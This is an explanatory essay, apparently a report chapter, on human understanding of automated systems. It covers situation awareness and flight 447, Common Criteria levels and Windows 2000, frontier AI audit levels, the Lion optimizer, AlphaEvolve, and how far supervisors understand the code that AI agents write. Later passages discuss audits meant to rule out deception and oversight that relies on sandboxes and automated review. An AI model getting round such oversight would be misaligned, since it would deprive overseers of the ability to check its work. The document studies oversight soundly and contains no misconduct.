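Endsley and Esin Kiris used questions of this kind in a 1995 experiment on navigation decisions. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that gives advice using stored rules, and their control over the decisions varied between conditions. The program then failed, and they had to decide for themselves. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Under full automation, participants perceived the basic information about as well as before but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was probably because people had switched from working with the information to passively watching it.

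This supports Bainbridge's argument about keeping an up-to-date picture, but not her argument about skills that fade over years, which a short experiment can hardly test. Choosing a route more slowly is also a much milder problem than losing control of an aircraft.

Endsley and David Kaber then compared several ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes simulations in which 30 people worked with automation that sometimes failed. While the automation worked, performance benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen actions. After a failure, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. However, situation awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, so automation does not always reduce it.

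"Degree of automation" means how much of a task a machine does, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, few studies had systematically tested the common assumption that a medium degree is best, and their results were mixed. The reasoning behind the assumption was that a medium degree provides some of the benefits of automation while keeping people involved.

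In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the data from 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Good routine performance is therefore a poor guide to how well people will take over. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. An autopilot is far beyond that point, because it also carries out the actions. Airlines still have reason to use autopilots, since the benefits occur on every flight and the losses only when something fails.

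### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

John Flach, a psychologist, warned in 1995 that explanations using situation awareness can be circular. Investigators who infer from a crew's errors that it lost situation awareness cannot then use that loss to explain the errors. In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly that terms like "situation awareness" are folk models, which replace one label with another and are so flexible that no evidence could count against them. Someone who knows how an accident ended can always find something the crew should have noticed.

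The BEA reports that an internal Air France safety review named situational awareness, decision-making and teamwork as by far the most significant factor in many events. The review treated the three as inseparable. Reviewers can't use poor awareness to explain poor decisions, or the reverse, if they can't tell the two apart.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is more than a label because researchers can measure it independently of performance. A person may understand a situation and still choose badly, or do well in a routine task without understanding it. The concept also leads to falsifiable predictions, such as that people with less awareness will respond worse to an unexpected failure. It also helps designers and trainers choose a remedy, since a better display may help someone who misunderstands the situation but not someone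 who lacks the skill to act.

This is a good defence of experiments like Endsley and Kiris's, which measure awareness with questions and record decision times separately. It helps less with accidents, because nobody could stop flight 447 and question the pilots. The recordings contain some evidence apart from the crash itself. For example, the flying pilot's remark about having speed suggests that he misjudged the speed. But his silence about the stall warning could mean that he didn't hear it, didn't believe it or didn't know what to do. These would be failures at different levels, or not failures of awareness at all. "He thought the aircraft was too fast" is a more useful explanation than "he lost situation awareness", because other evidence can support or contradict it.

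### Knowing the state and knowing the design

Situation awareness is knowledge of a system's present state, and it may be out of date within seconds. Knowing what the system does, how it works or why it was designed that way can remain useful for years. People use what they know about the design to interpret what they perceive of its present state.

The crew of flight 447 most urgently lacked knowledge of the aircraft's current state, since they never recognised that it was stalling. A pilot who knew this at 2:10:51 could have lowered the nose without knowing anything about Pitot probes or the 60-knot rule. An engineer who had designed the stall warning and entered the cockpit with the captain would have known that the aircraft could be stalling even when the warning was silent, but would still have had to work out what the aircraft was doing.

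Gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the design probably made the stall harder to recognise. The flying pilot may have believed that an A330 cannot stall, which is true only under normal law. The pilots needed to know what the system does, including which protections they had lost and what the shaking meant, but they didn't need to be able to trace how the flight computers worked.

The BEA made recommendations about both kinds of knowledge. It asked European and American regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would show pilots the aircraft's state directly. It also recommended training in all the control laws, so that pilots would know which protections they still had.

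Before the accident, Airbus, Air France and the authorities knew that ice could block the probes and concentrated on replacing them. They considered the remaining risk acceptable because a procedure existed and no crew in the known events had strayed far from its flight path. They did not notice how rarely crews used the procedure. Certification also depended on the assumption that pilots would have suitable training, but the authorities had no defined method for checking whether a training programme was good enough.

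## How deeply evaluators must understand a product: the Common Criteria and Windows 2000

Like the authorities that certified the A330, buyers of security products have to take a lot on trust. A bank can see that an operating system asks for a password, but it usually can't see the code that checks the password, and would probably need outside specialists to judge that code anyway. The Common Criteria is an international standard that such specialists follow when evaluating the security of IT products. Government agencies from countries including the United States, Germany and Japan developed it, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408.

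The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, which specify how much evidence about a system an evaluator must examine and how rigorously. The levels are therefore an attempt to set rules for how well an outsider must understand a product before vouching for it.

An evaluator can check only the claims that the developer states in a security target, which lists the requirements that the product's security functions must meet. These requirements may come from a protection profile, which sets out what buyers need from a type of product, such as operating systems, rather than from a particular product. Common Criteria (2022) defines "assurance" as grounds for confidence that the product meets these requirements.

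### Informal, semiformal and formal descriptions

At higher levels, the developer must describe the product more exactly and in more detail. An informal description uses ordinary language, such as "Five wrong passwords in a row lock an account for ten minutes." This leaves open what happens if someone enters the correct password during those ten minutes, or if the machine restarts.

A semiformal description uses a notation with a fixed grammar and a defined meaning. For the login check, it could be a table with a row for each state of the account (open or locked) and a column for each event (correct password, wrong password, restart, end of the ten minutes). An empty cell means the designer hasn't decided what happens in that case.

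In a formal description, the notation also rests on established mathematics, so people can use it to prove things. Let *S*(*u*) mean that user *u* has a session open, and *A*(*u*) that the product accepted *u*'s password for that session. A sensible rule is that in every state the product can reach,

*S*(*u*) → *A*(*u*) for every user *u*

To prove that a model of the product always obeys the rule, one first shows that the rule holds at startup, when nobody has a session, and then that no single event can lead from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. The rule must therefore hold after any sequence of events, including sequences that no tester thought of. The proof covers only the model, so if the real product has another way to open a session that the model leaves out, the product is insecure even though the proof is valid.

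### A login check at seven levels

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) defines the seven levels. ISO/IEC published a new edition in April 2026 with updated terminology and corrections but the same levels. The table shows what design information the developer must give the evaluator. "Source code" includes its equivalent for hardware, such as circuit drawings.

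| Level | Interface specification | Design | Source code | Internal structure | Formal model or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Functionally tested | Purpose, use and parameters of the interfaces that matter for security | Not required | Not required | No requirement | Not required |
| 2. Structurally tested | All interfaces to the security functions, with actions and error messages for those that enforce security | Basic, by subsystem | Not required | No requirement | Not required |
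| 3. Methodically tested and checked | As level 2, with a summary of what the other interfaces do | Fuller, by subsystem | Not required | No requirement | Not required |
| 4. Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | All interfaces in equal detail | By module | All available, with a sample matched to the design | No requirement | Not required |
| 5. Semiformally designed and tested | Semiformal, with additional error messages | Semiformal, by module | As level 4 | Well structured | Not required |
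| 6. Semiformally verified design and tested | As level 5 | Complete semiformal, by module | All matched to the design | As simple as possible | Formal model |
| 7. Formally verified design and tested | With a formal version | With a formal version of the high-level design | As level 6 | As level 6 | Formal model, and formal correspondence between descriptions |

Suppose an operating system has the login check described above. At level 1, the evaluator gets the product as a customer would, with its manuals and a simple specification. They can enter wrong passwords to see whether the account locks as the manual says, and search public sources for known weaknesses. They may not need the developer's help. They learn what the product does in the cases they try.

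At level 2, the specification must cover every interface to the security functions, so the evaluator can look for other ways in, such as a remote login or a password reset. The evaluator can also check whether error messages show an attacker which usernames exist, as they would if the product returned "unknown user" for one attempt and "wrong password" for another. The basic design shows which subsystem controls who gets in, and a separate description of the security architecture explains how the product prevents users from bypassing that control.

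At level 3, the developer must also show that the remaining interfaces do not enforce security. The evaluator can check, for example, that the command for changing the keyboard layout has no role in deciding who can log in. The developer must also have security measures at the site where it writes the code, so the evaluator can ask whether somebody could have tampered with the login check before the product shipped.

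The evaluator first sees source code at level 4. They can trace how the check works, including where the product stores the count of wrong passwords and whether a restart resets it. The developer must make all the code of the security functions available, but the evaluator doesn't have to read it all. Common Criteria (2009) explains that reading everything is impractical in almost all cases and would probably give no more assurance than well-chosen samples. A secret maintenance password in a part that nobody sampled could still go unnoticed.

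At level 5, semiformal descriptions make it easier to spot cases the lockout rule leaves undecided. The security code must also be well structured, so the evaluator can ask whether the login module can be judged separately or code elsewhere might change its decision. More documentation can't satisfy this requirement, because it applies to the product itself. Thompson's evolved circuit would surely have failed it, because some cells affected the output despite having no wired path to it.

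At level 6, the developer must match all the security code to the design, so the evaluator can look for code that corresponds to nothing in the design. This makes a secret password much harder to hide. The evaluator can also use a formal model to check a rule like *S*(*u*) → *A*(*u*).

At level 7, the interface specification and high-level design have formal versions too, so the evaluator can check whether a rule that holds in the model also holds in them. The evaluator must also confirm all of the developer's test results instead of a sample. The link between the design and the code still depends on matching and testing. The standard does not require a proof that the code is correct.

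Evaluators must also consider stronger attackers as the levels rise. The standard grades attackers by the effort they can make, which depends on their expertise, resources and motivation. At levels 2 and 3, evaluators look for weaknesses that an attacker with "basic" potential could exploit, and at levels 6 and 7 for those that need "high" potential.

The seven Common Criteria levels mostly measure how well the evaluator knows what the product does and how it works, and they cover only some of the design rationale. From level 2, the security target must derive its requirements from threats, policies and assumptions, which would show that a lockout after five failed logins is there to stop people guessing passwords. But the levels don't require the developer to explain why it chose five attempts rather than ten. They cover even less of what someone would need to know to change the product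 safely. The standard has requirements on how developers fix flaws, but none of the seven levels includes them. Developers often add them voluntarily.

High levels are expensive. ISO/IEC says level 4 is the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line, and level 7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function. Clifton (2019) reports in lecture slides that of more than 2,000 registered products, seven were at level 7, with or without added requirements. His examples include a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. Windows and Red Hat Linux were at level 4.

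### What the Windows 2000 certificate meant

Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. Microsoft sponsored the evaluation, which used the Controlled Access Protection Profile and covered the system with its third service pack and one further patch. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that this profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and threats from "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile was not meant to protect against determined, well-funded attackers, and it did not fully cover malicious developers or administrators.

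Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* put this in plain English as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, not to use email, and not to install software unless you trust its developer completely. He argued that a level is useless to a buyer who doesn't know which requirements the evaluators checked. A program that very reliably paints the screen red could earn level 4, but it would not help someone who needs a black screen. He acknowledged that no standardised profile for operating systems was more complete at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems were in the same position. He was also working on a rival operating system, EROS, which he expected to reach level 7 eventually.

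Shapiro thought level 4 itself meant little. He compared it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers, and wrote that evaluators inspect "essentially none of the code". A blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), replied that this was false. The rules of the time required evaluators to examine part of the code and to keep sampling if they found anything worrying. They also had to judge whether the design was sound, run their own tests and visit the developer's site.

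Although the blog post is right about the rules, Shapiro may have been nearly right about how little of the code the evaluators read. The same post cites an estimate of 60 million lines of code for Windows 2000. Someone reading 10,000 lines a day would need 6,000 days to read it all. Only part of that code implements security functions, but the evaluators can't have read more than a small fraction of the whole. The rules also required them to show only that the product resisted attackers with "low" potential, so their search for weaknesses, like the profile, was modest.

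Defenders of the standard often say that a level measures confidence in stated claims, not how secure a product is. ISO/IEC (2026) supports them in the introduction to the current edition, warning that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties and methods it used, and that a poor choice of either can make the results meaningless. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who reads "level 4" as a security score, but it doesn't refute Shapiro, who made the same point with his red screen.

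Shapiro and his critic disagree about how much to expect of buyers. The critic says in the blog post that it isn't the standard's fault if people compare products by level alone, and tells them to read the security target. But Shapiro notes that most customers lack the expertise to assess their own needs. The standard exists partly because buyers can't do this work themselves, so a certificate that only an expert can interpret helps them less than it should.

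The case also shows that deep understanding can't make up for evaluating a product against the wrong threats. A level 7 evaluation against the same profile would have given strong grounds for believing that Windows 2000 could cope with careless colleagues, but none for believing that it could resist determined attackers on the internet, however many proofs the evaluators had checked.

### How national schemes use the levels

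The levels had official status in the United States. According to the blog post, a policy issued in January 2000 required a Common Criteria evaluation for products that handle national security information, and the government offered profiles for developers to follow.

Since then, national schemes have relied less on levels. Common Criteria (2022) formally introduced "exact conformance", under which a security target can contain only the requirements in its profile. Profiles can also prescribe how to test each security function. The American scheme now evaluates products against approved profiles of this kind instead of awarding a level. Since 2014, the countries that accept each other's certificates have generally done so only up to level 2, unless the evaluation follows a profile they wrote jointly. The European Union's scheme, in use since 2025, has two grades of certificate, based on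 how demanding the search for weaknesses was.

These changes partly answer Shapiro's complaint about requirements, because two firewalls that meet the same profile have passed the same tests. But an evaluator who follows a prescribed list of tests may learn less about how a firewall works than one who must study its modules and code. A scheme with limited time and money may have to choose between comparable results and deep understanding.

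### Assurance levels for AI developers

In January 2026, a large group of researchers proposed a similar scale for companies that develop frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety and security claims using non-public information. Four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, would indicate how much confidence an audit provides.

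AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes even less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and internal processes. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

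Brundage and colleagues recommended that frontier AI developers in general start with AAL-1, and that the most advanced companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot audits to make them so.

The access Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors includes model internals, training processes, records of how a company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The amount of access would depend on the scope and level of the audit. To protect secrets, some auditors might read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Similarly, under the Common Criteria, a developer can insist that evaluators read source code at a site the developer chooses. For material too sensitive to share at all, Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-generated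 summaries. To rule out deception, an auditor would then also need grounds for trusting those summaries.

In their proposal, how long an audit's conclusions last matters more than how long the audit takes. AI systems change so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They would assess slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. The Windows 2000 certificate, by contrast, applied to one version of the system, and customers had to decide for themselves what it meant after the next patch.

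The AI proposal also partly avoids the problem of weak requirements. Auditors would check a company's claims and also compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice, and they could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Even so, people may read AAL-2 as a safety score, just as they read level 4 as a security score.

### Understanding a design or trusting a developer

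The two scales overlap, because evaluators can't understand a design that they aren't allowed to see. The Common Criteria also includes some protection against dishonest developers. For example, the developer must supply source code in the form its own programmers use, partly so that evaluators can be more confident they are examining the code that goes into the product.

But the higher levels of the two scales have different requirements. Level 6 of the Common Criteria requires a developer to explain the design module by module, match the code to it and keep the code simple enough to analyse. For AAL-4, a company must give auditors so much access that it could not hide anything important. So the AI scale mainly grades access, scope and how little the auditor has to take on trust. A deeper audit may well improve the auditor's understanding of the design, but the levels do not depend on that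 understanding.

This difference is easy to miss with ordinary software, because the developer usually understands the design and the auditor's main problem is getting access to that knowledge. A company that has trained a neural network could hand over everything it has and still be unable to explain how the network produces its answers. The network's numerical weights, together with the program that runs them, resemble source code in that anyone who has them can reproduce the system without making further design decisions. But level 4 of the Common Criteria also requires a description of the modules to match against the code, and no such description exists for most of what a network has learned.

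Brundage and colleagues had good reason not to base their levels on an explanation that companies may be unable to give. Other researchers have proposed evaluations based on understanding a trained model, which would be closer to the upper levels of the Common Criteria. Without such understanding, an AAL-4 audit could establish that a company's account of its model was honest, but not that it was right. An honest account could be more likely to be wrong when AI systems have done much of the design work, because the company's staff may be relying on explanations they have never checked.

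## A training method found by automated search: the Lion optimizer

A company that can't explain what its network has learned can usually still explain how it trained the network, because people devised the training method. Lion, a training rule found by an automated search, is an exception. Chen, Liang and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented it in February 2023 in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*.

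Lion is an optimizer. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each step of training, a program runs some examples through the network and measures its error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer turns these gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest kind changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, but in the opposite direction. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times.

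Most developers in 2023 used AdamW or a close variant. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which researchers call weight decay.

### Evolving a short program

Chen and colleagues wrote AdamW as a short list of statements, each applying a common mathematical function, and let a computer vary the list. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle, the computer picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a small random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. A change could insert a statement, delete one, or alter one of a statement's inputs. The researchers also tried random guessing, but the best of over two million randomly generated programs was much worse than AdamW.

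A program's score was the performance of a small network trained with it. The training took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but most did the same calculation as an earlier one, so the computer had to run only about a tenth of them. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

A program could suit its tests too closely, like Thompson's evolved circuit. The networks that Google wanted to train could need more than 10,000 times as much computing as the test networks. In some searches, programs kept scoring higher on the small task while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tried promising programs on a task ten times larger. If a program still beat the existing method there, they tried it on a task a hundred times larger.

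### From 21 statements to six

The program that became Lion had 21 statements, several of which did nothing useful. One subtracted a variable from itself, and another calculated a cosine that no other statement used. Software removed most of the useless statements by tracing which ones could affect the output, leaving 12 statements in the program.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 12 statements to six by hand. They deleted one because the value it stored would be overwritten at the start of the next step, so removing it could not change the result. Two others, which limited the size of the gradients and took their arcsine, did affect the result. Their only grounds for deleting these were experiments in which the trained networks were no worse without them.

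Three more statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. For 7, this gives 7 ÷ 7 = 1, and for −7, −7 ÷ 7 = −1. This was a roundabout way of keeping a number's sign and discarding its size, so people replaced the three statements with one.

The program also updated its running average in two stages, which people merged into one. Chen and colleagues used the rounded constants 0.9 and 1.1 to calculate that the merged average should keep 99% of its old value at each step. The unrounded constants give about 99.8%, which makes the average reach several times further back. This detail of the published rule therefore also came partly from the people who simplified the program.

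### One weight through one step

Let *w* be a weight, *g* its current gradient and *m* the running average of its past gradients. With the default settings, Lion first blends the two:

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

It then changes the weight, and finally updates the average:

new *w* = *w* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λw*)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here sign(*c*) is 1 if *c* is positive and −1 if it is negative. The learning rate *η* sets the step size, and *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. So each step moves every weight by a fixed amount in the direction that should reduce the loss, and also shrinks it in proportion to its size.

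Suppose *w* is 2, *m* is 0.02 and *g* is −0.05, with *λ* = 0.1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, *η* = 0.01. The blend is 0.018 − 0.005 = 0.013, which is positive, so its sign is 1. The shrinkage term is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.988, and the new average is 0.0198 − 0.0005 = 0.0193. The current gradient alone would have raised the weight, but the average contributed more to the blend, so the weight fell.

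If the gradient had been −0.3, the blend would have been −0.012 and the weight would have risen to 2 − 0.01 × (−1 + 0.2) = 2.008. A gradient of −30 would have produced the same new weight, because the update uses only the sign of the blend. But it would have changed the running average far more, which could have affected later steps.

### What people knew in early 2023

People knew what Lion did mainly from measurements. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an image classifier with 87 million weights reached 77.4% accuracy with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. When the researchers randomly altered the training pictures, a common way to improve a classifier, the gap was smaller, with 80.8% for Lion and 80.1% for AdamW. Lion also needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. But on the largest collection of text in the study, language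 models trained with Lion predicted words no better than those trained with Adafactor, another established optimizer. Chen and colleagues warned that Lion probably has no advantage when each step uses fewer than 64 examples. Someone with a new kind of network could only guess from these results how well Lion would work.

The mechanism is six statements long, and anyone who can follow them can calculate the next value of any weight by hand. But this isn't enough to predict where a weight will be after 100,000 steps, or whether the process will settle down at all.

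No one had a design rationale for the rule as a whole, though people had reasons for some of the choices around it. Weight decay came from AdamW, whose designers had included it deliberately. Chen and colleagues had limited the search to two stored variables per weight so that the result would need no more memory than AdamW. They chose Lion over the other programs the search produced because it was simple, used little memory and gave good results.

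The researchers could only suggest a reason for the sign step afterwards. Throwing away the size of the blend adds noise, which may stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The 87-million-weight classifier fit its training pictures less well with Lion than with AdamW, although it classified new ones better. This agrees with the suggestion, but many other differences between the optimizers could have caused the same result.

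People had to find out by trial which changes were safe. Lion uses 0.9 in the blend and 0.99 in the running average. When Chen and colleagues simplified the rule by using one number for both, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.5% with 0.9 and 79.9% with 0.99, both worse than AdamW. For language models, they found that 0.95 and 0.98 worked better. They could work out one adjustment from the mechanism: Lion's fixed pushes are usually larger than AdamW's, so it needs a smaller learning rate, typically by a factor of 3 to 10. The decay strength then has to go up, or the weights would shrink too little at each step.

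### A limit on every weight

Later in 2023, Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin worked out what problem Lion solves. According to their paper, *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, Lion searches for a low loss while keeping every weight between −1/*λ* and 1/*λ*.

If *λ* is 0.1, the limit should be 10. For a weight of 12, the shrinkage term is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, but the push is never larger than 1. Even if every gradient pushes the weight up, the shrinkage is larger by 0.2, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight drops to 11.998. The excess over 10 keeps shrinking by at least 0.1% per step, so it halves within about 700 steps. At exactly 10, the largest push only balances the shrinkage. At 8, the shrinkage term is only 0.8, so a push of 1 can still increase the weight, but never past 10.

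This happens quickly in real networks. When Lizhang Chen and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a decay strength of 10, all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps.

It is harder to show that Lion also finds a low loss inside these limits. The loss can go up on some steps, because the running average may keep pushing a weight in a direction that used to help. The researchers therefore looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs even when more obvious quantities go up and down. A damped pendulum has one: its height rises and falls, but its total energy only decreases. For Lion, once all the weights are inside the limits, the quantity is

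*H* = loss + *k* × the sum over all weights of (|*m*| + *λwm*)

where *k* is a positive constant. Each term in the sum is at least zero, because *λw* lies between −1 and 1. A term is exactly zero if the average gradient is zero, or if the weight is already at the limit towards which the average is pushing it. So when the sum reaches zero, no weight has anywhere useful to go, at least as far as the averages show.

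*H* always falls in an idealised version of Lion with infinitely small steps. With real steps, the proof leaves an error that depends on the learning rate. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found *H* partly by guesswork, working backwards from inequalities they knew to be true. They admit they have no physical intuition for why it works.

### What the explanation made possible

The explanation helps people choose the decay strength. If the network that best fits the training examples has no weight larger than 2, a decay strength of up to 0.5 still allows that network and mainly makes training faster. A higher value rules it out, which may still be worthwhile because a worse fit to the training examples sometimes leads to better performance on new ones. In one experiment, the final training loss began to rise once the decay strength passed about 0.56. Developers still have to try several values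 because nobody knows the largest useful weight before training.

People can also predict some effects of changing the rule. Lizhang Chen and colleagues showed how to calculate the new limit when certain other functions replace the sign function. One replacement limits the combined size of all the weights instead of each weight separately. Another tends to set many weights to zero. When the researchers trained image and language networks with several variants, the weights stayed within the predicted limits.

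The theory did not predict which variant would train the best network. The original sign function did best on two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but variants less like it did better on an older type of image network. The search had scored programs on small transformers, so Lion may be partly adapted to them.

The same theory later covered Muon, an optimizer that hadn't come from this search. Muon works on whole matrices of weights, and developers had found that it performed well before they had much theory for it. Lizhang Chen, Li and Liu (2025) showed in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay limits how much each matrix can stretch its input, again to 1/*λ*. They could then use the theory to suggest further optimizers of the same family.

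The theory doesn't supply the missing design rationale, because no one chose the sign step in order to limit the weights. The search scored programs only by how well the trained networks performed. Limiting the weights may have improved those scores, which would help explain why Lion survived the search, but the theory doesn't establish this. A developer who adopts Lion today can have a good reason to keep its weight decay, even though that reason played no part in Lion's discovery.

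Lizhang Chen and colleagues could not say whether the search found a rule with such a tidy theory by coincidence. Another search, reported in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at updates based on signs, which makes pure luck less likely. But its result kept parts of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and its unusual settings may just suit the 500-step training runs used to score it. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the sign step's abrupt switch between −1 and 1 can stop some models from settling, and that a refined version of Lion uses a smooth curve instead.

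### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Lion's search changed programs at random. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that instead has Google's Gemini language models propose the changes. Automated tests score the resulting programs, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of successors to the models it uses.

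This discovery is easier to check than Lion. A faster way of multiplying the same matrices should give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences, and engineers can test whether it does without considering what kind of network will result. Lion is meant to produce a different network, so engineers have no old answer to compare it with.

AlphaEvolve produces ordinary code. Google DeepMind says this made one of the resulting programs, which assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres, easier to interpret, debug and predict. But a readable design isn't always obvious. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's report on the system's first year, chief scientist Jeff Dean says one of its circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPU chip. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest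 transformers while improving the model's quality. The report doesn't explain how the circuit or the faster training works.

Lion's rule stays the same throughout training. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent monitor training and rewrite the optimizer's source code during the run, with a separate rule for each group of weights if necessary. On image and language tasks for which nobody had tuned a method, the agent did at least as well as the best standard optimizer. Bai and colleagues can read the agent's code and recognise strategies in it, such as ways of preventing sudden jumps in the loss.

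A theory like the one for Lion would be much less useful for a reactive optimizer, whose rules may exist for only part of one run. The Texas group needed months to explain one rule, but their explanation applies to every network trained with it. For a reactive optimizer, researchers would have to explain how the agent chooses its rules, or prove that certain limits hold whatever it writes. But unlike random mutation, the agent can record a reason for each change when it makes it, and someone could test that reason by repeating part of the run without the change.

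The network's structure may also change during training. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that uses tools it builds itself to examine a network's internal state, diagnose what the network is failing to learn, and alter its data, objective, update rule or architecture. To find out why the finished network has a certain part, a person might therefore have to understand the tool used for the diagnosis as well as the code that made the change.

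### From a readable rule to an unreadable network

Even a complete explanation of an optimizer would leave most questions about the trained network open. Google has used Lion to train image classifiers, language models and a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, all with the same six statements. These systems differ in what they can do because of their data, architectures and objectives, and because of how millions of weights changed together over many steps.

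The theory provides a true but very general description of a finished network. If the decay strength was 0.1, every weight should be between −10 and 10. A network that recognises tumours could meet this condition, but so could one that has learned to recognise the hospital's label in the corner of each scan, or one that has learned nothing and whose weights are all zero. To tell them apart, someone has to test the networks or study what is inside them.

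## AI agents that write AI research code: what their supervisors understand

Anyone who knows a little algebra can read Lion's six statements in a few minutes. The programs that train a network, feed it examples and score its answers are much longer, and AI laboratories now have agents write much of this code. An agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, and so work through a task by itself. A researcher who supervises several agents may receive more code in a day than anyone could read carefully.

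### Delegation at OpenAI and Anthropic

Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first wrote their own code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files.

OpenAI published figures on its own use of agents in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The company estimated that in October agents completed, with no human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems,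 but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

Agents also do an amount of work that is hard for a person to follow. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the day's peak. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement.

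Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the estimate. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could approve the repair after reading and understanding it, or simply because the tests passed.

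Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had not written code by hand for eight months when Lichtenberg (2026) profiled him in June in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*. Cherny has published a series of steps by which a team can automate its programming. In the later steps, people stop reviewing the code and work on the specification and the context, which is the background information and instructions given to the agent. When something goes wrong at step 3, they ask what the agent hadn't been told, rather than whether anyone read the code, and make sure it has that information next time. Cherny wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and that he had just reached step 4. He relies on automated review and on sandboxes, which limit the damage an agent can do, and he warns teams to make sure they can trust these systems before they automate more.

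A supervisor at step 3 still needs to know a lot about what the program is for and what counts as good work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described writing down their tacit knowledge as context and standards for AI. This may preserve reasons that would otherwise go unrecorded. But people presumably acquired much of that knowledge by writing and repairing code, and their successors may do much less of that.

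### A trial with 52 programmers

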